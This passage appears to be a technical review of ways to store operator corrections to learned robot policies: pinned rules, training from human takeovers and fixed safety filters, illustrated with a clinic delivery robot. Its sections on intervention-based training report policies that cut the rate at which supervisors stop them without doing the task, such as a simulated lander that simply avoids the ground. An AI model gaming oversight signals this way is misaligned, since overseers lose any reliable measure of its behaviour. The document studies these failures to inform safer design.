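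A clinic can avoid much of this by relying less on perception. The pharmacy's order record already lists saline as a liquid, so a matcher that reads the record does not need to interpret an image. The clinic could also reverse the rule and let a load pass the stairs only if the record confirms it is dry. A robot that failed to recognise a load would then take a detour instead of risking a spill. Neither measure helps if someone puts an unrecorded bottle in the tray.

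### One sentence as a fixed shift

Some corrections concern the movement itself, as when the arm stops short of the shelf. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* shows how a sentence can become a shift without any retraining. A person watches a failed attempt and describes the error, and a language model converts the description into a direction of movement, a size and a time window. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward push between the first and second seconds of the task. The robot then executes

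a′(t) = a(t) + w·φ(t)

where a(t) is the policy's action at time t and w is the size of the push, with its sign giving the direction. The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and back to 0 within the time window, so the push starts and ends gently. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8 and "much" means 0.8 to 1.

The researchers moved the base of a real arm so that its policy began to miss its grasps. Corrective sentences that took 40 to 80 seconds to write raised success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed every time, with or without a correction. Corrections also could not help with more than 70% of the instructions on which the policies failed in simulation, because the policy had chosen the wrong object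 or lacked a plan, and a push cannot convey "the other bowl". The researchers wrote all the corrections, so it is unclear how well a nurse's corrections would work.

These shifts have a crude matcher that uses only the task's name and a clock, so each shift is applied whether or not the policy is about to fail. This can do harm. In one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave, the policy alone succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts. The correction fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail, leaving 38 successes.

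In general, if the policy fails with probability p, and a pin rescues a fraction r of those failures and spoils a fraction s of the successes, the pin helps only when

p·r > (1 − p)·s

A pin that prevents half of a policy's failures but turns a tenth of its successes into failures is worth keeping only while the policy alone fails more than one time in six. If the maker improves the policy, a useful pin can become unnecessary or start causing failures, even though nobody has changed it. Shifts from separate pins also add up. If two nurses each pin "a little lower" at 0.45 of the largest step, the arm moves down by 0.9 of that step, twice what either nurse asked for.

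*Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency (2026)* uses the robot's present progress, instead of elapsed time, to find the corresponding point in a remembered attempt and look up what came next. It then shifts the broad shape of the policy's movement toward the remembered one, up to a set limit, and leaves the fine detail unchanged. This should help when the robot runs a second early or late, though the robot can still retrieve the wrong memory.

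### Larger corrections do more harm

Software can also learn when and how to adjust a movement. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained *action editors*, small networks that adjust the output of a frozen policy. The editors learned by trial and error from whether tasks succeeded, with no operator involved, so they are evidence about correcting a policy's movements, not about human judgement.

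Editors trained on 112 simulated tasks raised success on 18 other tasks from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%. In the experiment, the policy executed five movements per chunk instead of its usual eight. With eight, it succeeded 41.2% of the time without editors, so their advantage over normal operation was only about 9 to 16 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then scaled the corrections down without retraining. In the table, "harm" is the share of all attempts in which the policy alone succeeded and the edited version failed. Training penalised the first two editors for departing from the policy. The third could depart from it without penalty, up to a fixed cap.

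| Share of the correction applied | Rewrites the action, with penalty: success / harm | Adds to the action, with penalty: success / harm | Adds to the action, with cap: success / harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.1% / 7.1% | 53.8% / 5.3% | 49.3% / 11.5% |
| 75% | 60.4% / 5.6% | 56.8% / 4.2% | 56.8% / 7.6% |
| 50% | 61.5% / 4.2% | 57.2% / 3.7% | 58.3% / 5.6% |
| 25% | 51.9% / 4.3% | 51.6% / 3.8% | 56.3% / 5.4% |

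Halving the corrections reduced harm and raised success for all three editors. The capped editor caused the most harm at full strength, probably because a cap doesn't discourage corrections right at the limit. Anyone writing a shift pin would do well to try half the intended size first.

The experiments also support narrow scopes. An editor trained on two tasks succeeded in 93.5% of attempts at those tasks and 1.0% of attempts at the 18 others. In a second simulator, an editor trained on four tasks raised success on them by about 10 points but cut success on 12 others from 71% to 25%. Changing the written instruction given to the main editors made almost no difference to their success, so an editor can't be relied on to detect that it is being used on the wrong task, and something outside it has to switch it off.

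### Rules in plain language

A robot controlled by a written program can store corrections as ordinary sentences. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for a real robot arm. When a program failed, a person said what was wrong, and the model turned the remark into a short rule in a permanent library. The model read the whole library before writing each new program.

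Six people taught the arm to stand a cup on a table and then to stand a box on a shelf. With the library from the first task, they gave an average of 0.83 corrections per attempt, compared with 4.67 with an empty library. When the arm attempted the second task with no further help, it succeeded for four of the six people with the library and for none without it. The sample is tiny, but the effect is large. The arm failed the second task for two of the three people who had given only one correction. A grasp that succeeds by luck attracts no correction, so the library has no rule to apply when that grasp later fails.

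These rules are easy to read, but they are only advice. A language model given the rule "never carry liquids past the staircase" may still write a program that breaks it. A separate component has to check the finished program or the robot's movements to make the rule binding, and this again requires a reliable matcher.

### Old rules and too many rules

Pins are easy to undo. Deleting one restores the policy's earlier behaviour exactly if nothing else has changed, whereas a correction trained into the policy's parameters has no single line to delete. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of how robots adapt without retraining, that where a robot stores what it has learned determines how long that learning lasts and how someone can reset it. They add that a retained correction helps only while its conditions remain valid.

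The second point is serious for pins. If the clinic puts a gate across the stairs, the staircase pin will keep causing needless detours. If a technician moves the real arm's base back, the shift that compensated for the original move will presumably make the arm miss. An automatic expiry date solves this for shifts but is dangerous for prohibitions, since if a pin lapses overnight, the robot could carry saline past an open staircase the next morning. Prohibitions should probably stay in force until a person reviews them, and shifts should lapse whenever someone updates the policy or moves the hardware.

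*BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot memory in which each record has a period of validity, a source, the time of its last revision and a status such as "stale" or "conflicting". The robot treats an old record as something to check by looking again, because a key last seen in a drawer may have moved. Changes to the memory's own rules must pass a replay on separate episodes before they take effect. The system is for remembering people, places and objects, and nobody has shown that it keeps safety rules up to date, but a pinned correction could carry the same fields.

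Conflicts and false matches also become more likely as pins accumulate. A clinic with 200 pins has 19,900 pairs that might conflict. If each pin wrongly matches one delivery in a thousand, and the errors are independent, about 18% of deliveries will have at least one false match. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills (2026)* addresses the accumulation by grouping spoken corrections and working pieces of code into more general skills, which the robot retrieves when they seem relevant. It reports more success on new tasks than methods that only look up relevant feedback. But merging binding rules can drop a restriction that someone set. If software combines "no liquids past the staircase" and "no glass on the ramp" into "avoid slopes with fragile loads", a rule that neither author wrote, the robot may now carry a plastic bottle of saline past the stairs.

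## The view that corrections should be trained into the policy

On this view, an operator's correction should change the policy itself, so that the robot stops proposing the mistake. For example, a pin about liquids and the staircase does not apply when the clinic robot carries a tray of open specimen jars down a steep loading ramp. People who favour training argue that no list of rules will ever cover such unforeseen cases, but that a policy trained on enough corrections may handle many of them.

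There is some evidence that corrections spread in this way, though they help far less at uncorrected positions than at corrected ones. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm four table-top tasks, such as pouring from a cup and fitting a part into a housing. For each task, they then corrected the arm at three object positions where it almost always failed, and in one unfamiliar situation. Success at the three positions rose from 3% to 86%. Over a grid of 30 positions in the same area, it rose from 50% to 65%. If the grid includes the three corrected positions, they account for a little over half of that gain, and success at the other 27 rose by about 8 percentage points.

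### How a takeover becomes training data

The oldest way to train a policy from people is to record demonstrations and adjust the policy until its actions match theirs. But demonstrations only cover situations that a competent person gets into. Once the robot drifts half a metre toward the stairs, its camera shows scenes that no demonstration contains, so it is likely to make another error and drift further.

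In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot runs its own policy, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The trainer adds these answers to the demonstrations, retrains the policy on all the data and repeats the cycle, so the data come to include situations the robot reached through its own mistakes.

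People find it awkward to specify the right joystick movement when the robot isn't responding to the joystick. HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version of DAgger from 2019, therefore lets the person take over whenever they choose and uses their actions during the takeover as new training examples. If a nurse steers a clinic robot away from the stairs, for example, those steering movements are added to the training data.

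Training on corrections can teach a robot the wrong lesson. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that HG-DAgger ignores when the person chose to step in, so a robot may learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them. The clinic robot could learn to turn round reliably at the top of the stairs but still drive there every morning with the saline.

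Later methods use the timing of takeovers. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the Sirius system treats each takeover both as an example to copy and as evidence of how much the person trusted the robot, and weights the recorded data accordingly. A nurse who grabs the joystick has presumably just stopped trusting the policy, so the robot's movements immediately before the takeover should count for less in training than the nurse's own.

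RLIF goes further and can do without the person's actions altogether. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The start of an intervention gives a reward of −1, and every other moment gives 0. The software estimates the long-run value Q of taking action a in situation s, using the relation

Q(s, a) = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

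where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. This passes the penalty backwards in time. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads inevitably to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.6, so the policy learns to turn toward the lift well before the landing. RLIF doesn't need the nurse to steer well, only to step in at the right moments.

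HIL-SERL combines reinforcement learning with takeovers and keeps two *replay buffers*, which store past experience for reuse in training. One holds everything that happens while the robot practises, whoever is in control. The other starts with the demonstrations and also receives every correction. For example, the practice buffer might contain 10,000 recorded steps, 200 of them corrections, and the demonstration buffer might contain those 200 plus 800 demonstration steps. If each round of training draws equally from both, corrections make up 11% of the data the policy learns from, compared with 2% if training drew only from the practice buffer.

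Training corrections into the policy takes a lot of human work. When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, it reached 83.7% success with a human intervention rate of 54.0%. In their own system, a program makes most of the corrections, using scripted movements and a recorded demonstration. That system reached 89.7% success with an intervention rate of 0.8%, and people could still take over as an outside safety measure. This saves labour, but most of the corrections in the training data no longer express a person's judgement about what the robot should do.

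Nudges are another way to save labour. In *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation*, Pan, Cheng and Hughes (2025) compared full takeovers with an offset that fades after the operator lets go:

a′(t) = a(t) + v·(1 − r)^(t − t₀)

Here a(t) is the policy's action, v is the operator's last offset, t₀ is the time step when they gave it, and r is its rate of decay. With r at 10% per step, a 20-millimetre offset still moves the arm by 7 millimetres ten steps later.

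Operators who used these offsets had to intervene in about 30% fewer time steps than those who took over fully. Part of that reduction arises because steps in which an old offset is still acting do not count as interventions. The policy started from 20 demonstrations per task and received ten more corrected runs in each of three rounds. Its average score at picking artificial raspberries rose from 0.15 to nearly 0.9, with half marks for picking one up but failing to deliver it. On a second task, wiping a stain off a whiteboard, the first round barely helped, and Pan and colleagues suspect that the robot's cameras had not captured the stain clearly. The experiment shows that fading offsets are easier to give, but it does not show that they teach the policy more than full takeovers, because Pan and colleagues did not train a policy on full takeovers for comparison.

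### What the proofs promise

DAgger became influential partly because it came with a proof. Suppose a task takes T decisions, the policy errs in a fraction ε of them, and each decision costs up to one unit if things are going wrong. A policy that has only copied demonstrations may cost as much as T²·ε more than the expert, because one early error can spoil every later step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

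J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε + a constant

where J is the expected total cost and u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. The error rate ε now refers to situations that the robot's own policies reached.

For a delivery of 200 decisions with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound for copying is 40 units. If the expert can always recover from a wrong action while losing at most 5 units, the DAgger bound is 1 unit plus the constant. However, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u·T, which is 1,000 here, and Pan and colleagues ran three. The proof also requires the expert to judge every situation the robot reaches, but a nurse who takes over only occasionally leaves most of them unjudged.

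More importantly for an operator, ε is an average. If one decision in 2,000 concerns whether to take a liquid past the stairs, a policy that disobeys the nurse on that decision every time and gets everything else right has an error rate of 0.05%, which is easily within the bound.

Pronovost and colleagues prove something different about their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It learns from emergency stops alone, and chooses the policy π that minimises

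I(π) + ω·Ψ(π)

where I is the rate at which the supervisor intervenes, Ψ measures how far the new policy departs from the original one, and ω sets how much that departure counts. The core of the proof is short. The new policy's total is no higher than the original's, since it is the minimum. Its departure from the original cannot be smaller than the original's departure from itself. So its intervention rate can't be higher, and Pronovost and colleagues show that it is strictly lower unless the original rate was already the lowest possible.

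The result assumes that the supervisor's decision to intervene depends only on the present situation and action, that training can choose among all possible policies, and that it finds the exact minimum. Real networks and nurses do not meet these conditions. RIFT still worked well when Pronovost and colleagues added reaction delays and random errors, but they tested it only in simulation, with a trained policy as the supervisor.

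A robot can also lower its intervention rate without succeeding at its task. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, whereas RIFT landed because it stayed close to an original policy that already had some idea of how to land. How much a robot can learn from being stopped depends on when the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the ideal one, only the ideal policy is never stopped. But if the nurse steps in only when liquids get near the stairs, a robot can also avoid being stopped by never leaving the store room.

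Like DAgger's guarantee, RIFT's does not cover any individual correction. Suppose staff stop the clinic robot 12 times a week, ten times over gloves and twice over saline. If an update cuts the glove stops to three and raises the saline stops to four, the total falls from 12 to seven, in line with the guarantee, but the robot heads for the stairs with saline twice as often.

### Copying the operator or practising

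Training methods also differ in whether the policy should do what the operator did. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, tested this with a humanoid robot that stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. They left its policy unchanged and added a small correction on top:

a = a_policy + g·r

The gate g is either 0 or 1 and decides whether the correction r applies. Using eight to ten corrected attempts per task, the system learned when to open the gate from the five recorded moments before each human correction began. It also learned which combinations of joints people tend to move, which reduced the arm's seven joints to two or three useful directions. The robot then practised alone, and reinforcement learning set the size and direction of r according to whether the task succeeded.

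The unaided policy succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, and the full method, Adaptive Residual Correction, in 27. A network trained to copy the human corrections directly succeeded in 11. On tray stacking, it succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts, compared with 7 for the unaided policy. The comparison somewhat favours Adaptive Residual Correction, which had two extra rounds of practice. Still, the result suggests that a correction which rescued one attempt may not be a good movement to repeat.

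However, the successful method did not do what the operators had shown it. When Singh and colleagues restricted a copying network to the same joint directions, it and the practised network pushed the same way along the main direction in only 38% of cases where the correction was more than trivial. The practised corrections were also about a quarter as large as the copied ones. In recordings of marker insertion that the gate had not learned from, it anticipated only 17 of 36 human corrections.

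This is fine for stacking cups, where the operator only wants the cup to end up in the right place, but it is worse for prohibitions. If the reward counts a delivery as a success whenever the saline arrives on time, the clinic robot may learn through practice to go back to the staircase route because it is shorter. Someone has to build the reason for the nurse's correction into the reward.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, trains robot policies through both copying and practice. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe RECAP, a method that trains a second network to estimate how long the robot needs to finish its task. Actions that improve this estimate enough get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The policy learns from all of these actions, with the label as part of its input, and always receives "positive" when the robot is at work. Human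 corrections count as positive without any check. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that stepping in can disrupt the task. In the first version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also wrote that even experts can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed by intervening.

On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. Training for cardboard box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person stepped in. Output fell after the first round and doubled after the second. On a simpler laundry task, training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, gave worse results.

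In the experiment closest to an operator's goal of removing one particular mistake, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, which people marked as successes or failures but did not correct, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that training can remove a specific fault. But if a policy avoided the staircase 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have only a 54% chance of completing 20 saline deliveries without an error.

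A newer method from Physical Intelligence works faster by leaving the large model unchanged. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that edits the large model's proposed movements and improves while the robot practises. It learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than people could by remote control, using 15 minutes of robot data from a two-hour session. According to *RL Token* (2026), the paper on this method, the replay buffer stores both the action the robot executed and the one the large model proposed. When a person steps in, their action replaces the stored proposal. Training keeps the small network close to that stored action, so it now pulls the network toward the person's correction. The network can still depart from the correction if it predicts a higher reward for another action, so even with this method the correction influences the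 robot's behaviour without fully determining it.

### When training undoes a correction

An update changes the policy's parameters to reduce errors on the current training data. It does not protect earlier corrections or other behaviour missing from that data, so the policy can lose them. Engineers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

Welte and colleagues measured it by training the same policies in several ways. In the table, "corrected positions" are the three positions per task where the arm had been failing, and "whole grid" is the average over all 30 positions. The small add-on has about 10,000 adjustable numbers and leaves the original policy unchanged. A second network, called the gate, decides when the add-on should act.

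| Training method | Corrected positions | Whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3% | 50% |
| Retrain the policy on corrections only | 91% | 37% |
| Retrain on corrections and past successes | 91% | 58% |
| Small add-on without a gate | 69% | 54% |
| Small add-on with a gate | 86% | 65% |

Retraining on corrections alone worked well at the corrected positions, but elsewhere it caused many previously successful attempts to fail. Testing only the corrected positions would have missed these failures. Mixing in a few recordings of past successes prevented them, and the gated add-on did better still over the whole grid.

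Even the gated add-on let one correction override another. In the cube pick-and-place task, the unfamiliar position lay close to another position that also needed correcting, but the two required different arm movements. After training, the arm succeeded in all ten attempts at the unfamiliar position but only three out of ten at its neighbour. Welte and colleagues attribute this to the add-on applying the unfamiliar position's correction at the neighbouring one. The clinic could have the same problem if the nurse teaches the robot to keep left at the landing and a porter teaches it to keep right at the lift door two metres away.

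All the corrections in this experiment went into training together, so the experiment doesn't show how well an old correction survives months of later updates, which is what the nurse would most want to know. The usual safeguard is to keep old recordings and train on them again. Pan and colleagues draw half of each training batch from the original demonstrations and half from corrections. Each corrected run therefore supplies about 5% of the training data when there are ten, but only 0.05% when there are 1,000. A correction that the nurse gave once in January may have almost no influence by December unless someone gives it extra weight.

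RECAP guards against gradual drift by starting each round from the original pre-trained model and training on all the data for the task so far. An old correction then lasts as long as its recording stays in the data, which also matters if someone later asks the clinic to remove one person's corrections. Each round took an average of 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. Smaller updates take much less computing. The add-on in *FlowCorrect* trained in about 30 minutes, though only after people had corrected each fault ten times.

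Customers will increasingly be able to do this themselves. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets them train its latest models on their own data. A clinic using it could save the situation behind every past correction as a test and reject any update that fails one. Testing the model on a single recorded image would prove little, so each test should vary the lighting, the load and the robot's starting position.

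### Pinning and training the same correction

The obvious reply to these problems is to use both methods. The nurse can pin "Never carry liquids past the staircase" and also let the policy learn from the takeover. The pin applies at once, while training needs more examples and at least half an hour. If a later update erases what the policy learned, the pin still blocks the route. Training may also make the robot carry open jars more carefully on the ramp, which the pin does not cover. For prohibitions, using both seems clearly better than using either alone.

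Training shift corrections into the policy can backfire. Suppose the arm stops two centimetres too high above a shelf, and a pin lowers it by two centimetres. If the policy then learns from recordings of the corrected movement, the arm will reach the right height by itself, and the pin will push it two centimetres too low. This is another reason for shift pins to lapse at every update, though someone should test the arm without the pin first.

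A pin can also hide that the policy has forgotten a correction. As long as the pin blocks every saline delivery near the stairs, staff see the robot behave well, whether the policy has learned the correction or still proposes the same route every morning. Operators can detect this by recording what the policy proposed as well as what the robot did, as *RL Token* does for training purposes. If the pin overrode the policy twice a week before an update and ten times a week after it, the update has probably undone the correction.

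Blocks make poor training data unless someone checks them. With the liquid matcher described earlier, half of all blocks were mistaken. If software fed every block back to the policy as a correction, half of the corrections would train the robot to take a detour when carrying gloves. A false alarm that delays one delivery by a few minutes would then become learned behaviour, and deleting the pin would no longer fix it.

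## The view that a fixed safety limit should outrank both robot and operator

A nurse who takes over a clinic robot can drive it down the stairs just as a bad policy can. If the operator can always override the robot, nothing prevents this, and a robot that stores or learns the operator's corrections may repeat the mistake. Control engineers therefore often favour a safety filter that enforces a fixed limit on every command, whether it comes from the policy or a person.

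Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, studied a job in which the operator's errors are the danger. A person in a virtual-reality headset steers a humanoid's arm toward one of two neighbouring switches on a wall, and a slip of the hand could make the tool hit the wrong one. In a simulated task with push-buttons, unfiltered commands led to a safe result in 5 of 9 runs, and filtered commands did so in all 9. The sample is small, but it shows that commands can need correcting even when no learned policy is moving the arm.

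### Simplex and shields

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor switches a robot from a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, to a simple one before the complex one causes an accident. The simple controller may only be able to brake, but engineers can check it thoroughly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) cites a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh and colleagues, who proposed the design as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. Aviation has adopted the general idea under the name *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists an ASTM International standard practice for bounding the behaviour of aircraft that contain complex functions.

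The hard part is deciding when to switch. With the braking figures used earlier, the clinic robot needs 0.6 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. To keep it 3 metres from the stairs, the monitor has to switch at 3.6 metres. If it switches at 3.2 metres, the robot will stop too close even if the simple controller brakes perfectly. The monitor must switch while the robot is in its *recoverable set*, the states from which the simple controller can still avoid every forbidden state.

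A *shield* applies the same test to each proposed action. Suppose the robot is 3.62 metres from the stairs and the next movement would take it 2 centimetres closer. The shield allows the movement because the robot could still stop in time after making it. It blocks the movement after that and brakes the robot instead.

Shields need further assumptions when people are nearby. The method in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) can override any controller, but its guarantee holds only if people also take certain backup actions when necessary, such as braking to avoid hitting the car in front. A shield for a clinic robot might rely on visitors stepping aside when the robot approaches slowly, which a toddler might not do.

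The fallback can also do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software had misread the situation and started to pull over, normally a cautious move, when it should have stayed still.

### Deriving a speed limit

Switching controllers abruptly can be disruptive, so many engineers prefer a limit that tightens gradually. They choose a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and allow only commands that satisfy

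ḣ ≥ −α·h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. Control theorists call such a region *forward invariant* and call h a *control barrier function*.

Suppose the clinic robot is driving straight toward a patient who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them, d_min the smallest distance allowed and v the commanded speed. The natural choice is h = d − d_min. Because the patient isn't moving, d shrinks at speed v, so ḣ = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(d − d_min), or

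v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 2 per second, d_min = 0.5 metres and d = 0.9 metres, the limit is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 metres per second. The filter sends 0.8 to the wheels if the policy outputs 1.2, and also if the nurse takes over and commands 1.0. A command of 0.3 passes unchanged. For an arm with many joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the original one.

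A robot that always drives at the speed limit slows as it approaches the patient and, in theory, never gets as close as half a metre. After half a second, it is 0.65 metres away and may move at only 0.29 metres per second.

This derivation assumes that the wheels reach any commanded speed at once, but in practice a safe value of α depends on the brakes. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds needs 0.4 metres to stop from 0.8 metres per second, the limit at 0.9 metres, so it would stop exactly at the half-metre line. Raising α to 3 to make deliveries faster would raise that limit to 1.2 metres per second, and the same robot would stop 6 centimetres from the patient.

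The filter also has to check every movement. If it checks only at the start of an action chunk that lasts 0.8 seconds, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 64 centimetres before the next check and ends up 26 centimetres from the patient.

### When the person moves or the distance is wrong

If the patient walks toward the robot at speed w, the gap shrinks at v + w, and the condition becomes

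v ≤ α(d − d_min) − w

If the patient approaches at w = 1 metre per second, the limit in the example is −0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to back away. A filter that treats the patient as stationary would allow the robot to move forward at 0.8 metres per second, and the two would come within half a metre of each other in about 0.3 seconds. If the robot has its back to a wall, no command satisfies the condition.

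An error in the measured distance causes a similar problem. If the camera overestimates the gap by 20 centimetres, the filter computes a limit of 1.2 metres per second and allows the full speed the policy requests. If the error persists, the robot can creep to within about 30 centimetres of the patient while the camera still reads 50. An engineer can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but this requires knowing how large the error can get.

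Yang and colleagues combine these factors in a formula for the separation that a robot needs from a walking person:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2b) + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s is its braking time, b is its deceleration, and Z is an allowance that includes sensing errors. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1.0, the example gives a required separation of 1.90 metres. The example then delays the robot's reaction by 60 milliseconds, cuts its deceleration from 2.0 to 1.2 metres per second squared and adds 10 centimetres of sensing error. These changes raise the required separation to 2.86 metres, mostly because of the weaker braking. Someone 2 metres away would seem safe by the original figure but be 86 centimetres too close. A limit that operators cannot change still needs regular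 checking, because brakes wear and loads vary.

Safety filters can still allow frequent contact with moving objects. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated robot, with hazards moving at 5 centimetres per second, far slower than a person walks. Contact was recorded in 82% of flagged runs without the filter and 48% with it. These figures cover only flagged runs, so they do not show how much the overall collision rate fell.

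Where nobody can write down a suitable h, researchers may train a network to approximate one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) acknowledges that its learned barrier has no derived error bound, and checks it by simulation instead. The check reports both how often the barrier wrongly labels a state safe and how much of the space it correctly labels safe, because a barrier that labelled every state unsafe would make no such errors but would never let the robot move. A learned barrier therefore gives a statistical safety guarantee, although it may look like a physical one.

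### Filtering a human's commands

The filter that Liu and colleagues built for electrical switching also runs on a real humanoid. Before each job, the robot's head camera measures the panel and the software fits boxes around the cabinets and walls. The software leaves out the switch the operator has selected, which the tool must touch, and keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything else. If the operator keeps pushing the tool against this boundary, the arm returns to its starting position and waits for recalibration and a new command. In 12 rounds, the robot operated the target switch 10 times and never the wrong one.

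But the operator still decides what the filter protects. If the operator selects the wrong switch, the filter protects the one they should have selected. The software also models the panel only once, so it would not account for a colleague who later reached in.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter against a more determined operator. On a modified F-16 fighter jet, their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and measures how close the jet would come to breaking a limit. It then executes

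u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup

where u is the command sent to the aircraft and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the jet nears the edge of its recoverable set. This has the same form as a nudge, except that the shares depend on the danger. In 14 scenarios over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, location or acceleration, the limits held every time. This is strong evidence that a filter can restrain a person, at least on a vehicle with a well-understood model and boundaries that stay put.

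In a study of remote steering, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) found that participants preferred either no assistance or assistance within a barrier. How a filter intervenes may also matter to operators. *Safety with Agency* (2025) contrasts a filter that takes the driver's input into account with a last-resort filter, which acts only when the car reaches the boundary and then ignores that input.

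### What LeanSafeHRC proves

A filter is software, so it can have bugs. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) addresses this with a safety monitor written in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. The monitor takes in the robot's speed, its distance from a person, the contact force, and any emergency signal. It compares the measurements with preset thresholds and assigns a risk level, which determines the response.

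| Risk level | What can trigger it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No threshold crossed | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves three main theorems about this program. *Policy soundness* means the monitor never selects a response that its rules forbid at the computed risk level. *Safe continuation* means it lets the robot carry on unrestricted only when that level is "safe". *Minimal intervention* means it always selects the mildest response the rules allow, so it does not trigger an emergency stop when slowing down would be enough. Rashid also proves that an additional violation can never lower the risk level.

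These results cover every possible input, which testing cannot do, and they apply to the code that runs. But they are modest, because the rules amount to a four-row table. The theorems also hold for any choice of thresholds, including poor ones, so all three would still be true if a clinic set the stopping distance to 1 centimetre.

The proofs also do not cover the sensors. If a scanner reports 2 metres when the patient is 40 centimetres away, the monitor may correctly classify the false reading as safe, and the robot will keep moving. Rashid leaves collecting sensor data and validating thresholds to whoever builds the robot. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, so it does not predict where a walking person will be in half a second. Rashid ran it on seven invented scenarios and has not yet connected it to a robot or live sensors. A physical safety guarantee would need evidence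 about the sensors and brakes as well as the proofs about the decision logic.

### Counting the hazards that have a barrier

One filter rarely covers everything that can go wrong. Yang and colleagues propose a measure of how far a robot's safety still depends on its learned policy:

coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards

A critical hazard is one rated intolerable in the risk assessment. A barrier is policy-independent if it does not rely on the learned policy. Mechanical limits and separate safety filters are examples.

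Suppose the clinic lists five critical hazards: the robot drives down the stairs, hits a patient, traps a finger, drops vials on someone or pulls over a shelf. A map-based speed limit guards against the stairs, a laser scanner against hitting a patient and a gripper force limit against trapping a finger. These barriers cover three of the five hazards, or 60%. Only the policy's skill prevents the robot from dropping vials or pulling over a shelf, so the clinic needs fresh evidence on those two hazards when the maker installs a new policy. It needs to recheck the other three mainly when the barriers, their sensors or the surroundings change.

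Yang and colleagues caution that the percentage doesn't measure the remaining risk, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing and timing. The percentage can also easily make a system look safer than it is. Two barriers that share a camera count separately but can fail together. A safety-rated stop also counts, and the definition doesn't specify who or what must trigger it, so a maker might claim coverage from a stop button that nobody is close enough to press. The list of uncovered hazards is probably more useful than the percentage.

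### Who may change the limit

One clause of the Machinery Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) comes close to this view. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, including during a learning phase. The control system of a self-evolving machine also must not take it beyond its defined task and movement space.

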